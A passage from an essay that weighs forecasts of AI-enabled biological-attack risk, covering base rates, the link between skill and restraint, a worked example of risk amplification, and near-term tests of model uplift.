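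The historical record can't rule out the risks that forecasters now estimate. Even if the risk were 1.5 per cent a year, the world would have about a two-in-three chance of going 25 years without an event. The record also covers a period when the barriers were mostly still in place, while the dispute is about what happens as they weaken.

People with the skills to carry out a biological attack may also be less likely to attempt one. Becoming a competent virologist takes years of study, and by the end the person has colleagues, a career and usually a family to lose. Many of those who might want to do something terrible drop out, fail or get noticed along the way. If so, attacks are rare both because few people have the knowledge and because those who acquire it are less likely to misuse it. Multiplying the number of biologists by the share of angry people in the general population would then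 overestimate the danger. There are exceptions, though. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a government laboratory sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

But this argument becomes a reason for concern if AI lets people skip the training. Suppose 1,000 trained people each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting in a given year, and AI gives the same ability to 9,000 untrained people who are each ten times as likely to act. The number of capable people grows tenfold, but the yearly risk grows 91-fold. Sceptics who rely on the link between skill and restraint should therefore want to measure how much of the skill a model can replace, as their opponents do.

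Their last objection is that nobody can check the forecasts, which is true of the headline numbers. Someone who began by thinking yearly risks of 0.3 per cent and 1.5 per cent equally likely would, after 50 years without an event, still think the lower figure less than twice as likely as the higher one. If an event did occur, people might disagree about whether to count it, as they have over COVID-19. Forecasters who were right about the laboratory trial may not be right about the risk either, though the 15 who predicted the trial best gave somewhat lower risk estimates, with a median of 0.18 per cent before they saw the results and 0.10 per cent after.

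Near-term forecasts are easier to test. People who expect steady erosion and people who expect the barriers to hold can both predict now what share of novices will finish Active Site's tasks with the models of 2028, how far open-weight models will trail in biology, and how small a team will be able to complete a given project. Within a few years, one side's forecasts will have proved less accurate.
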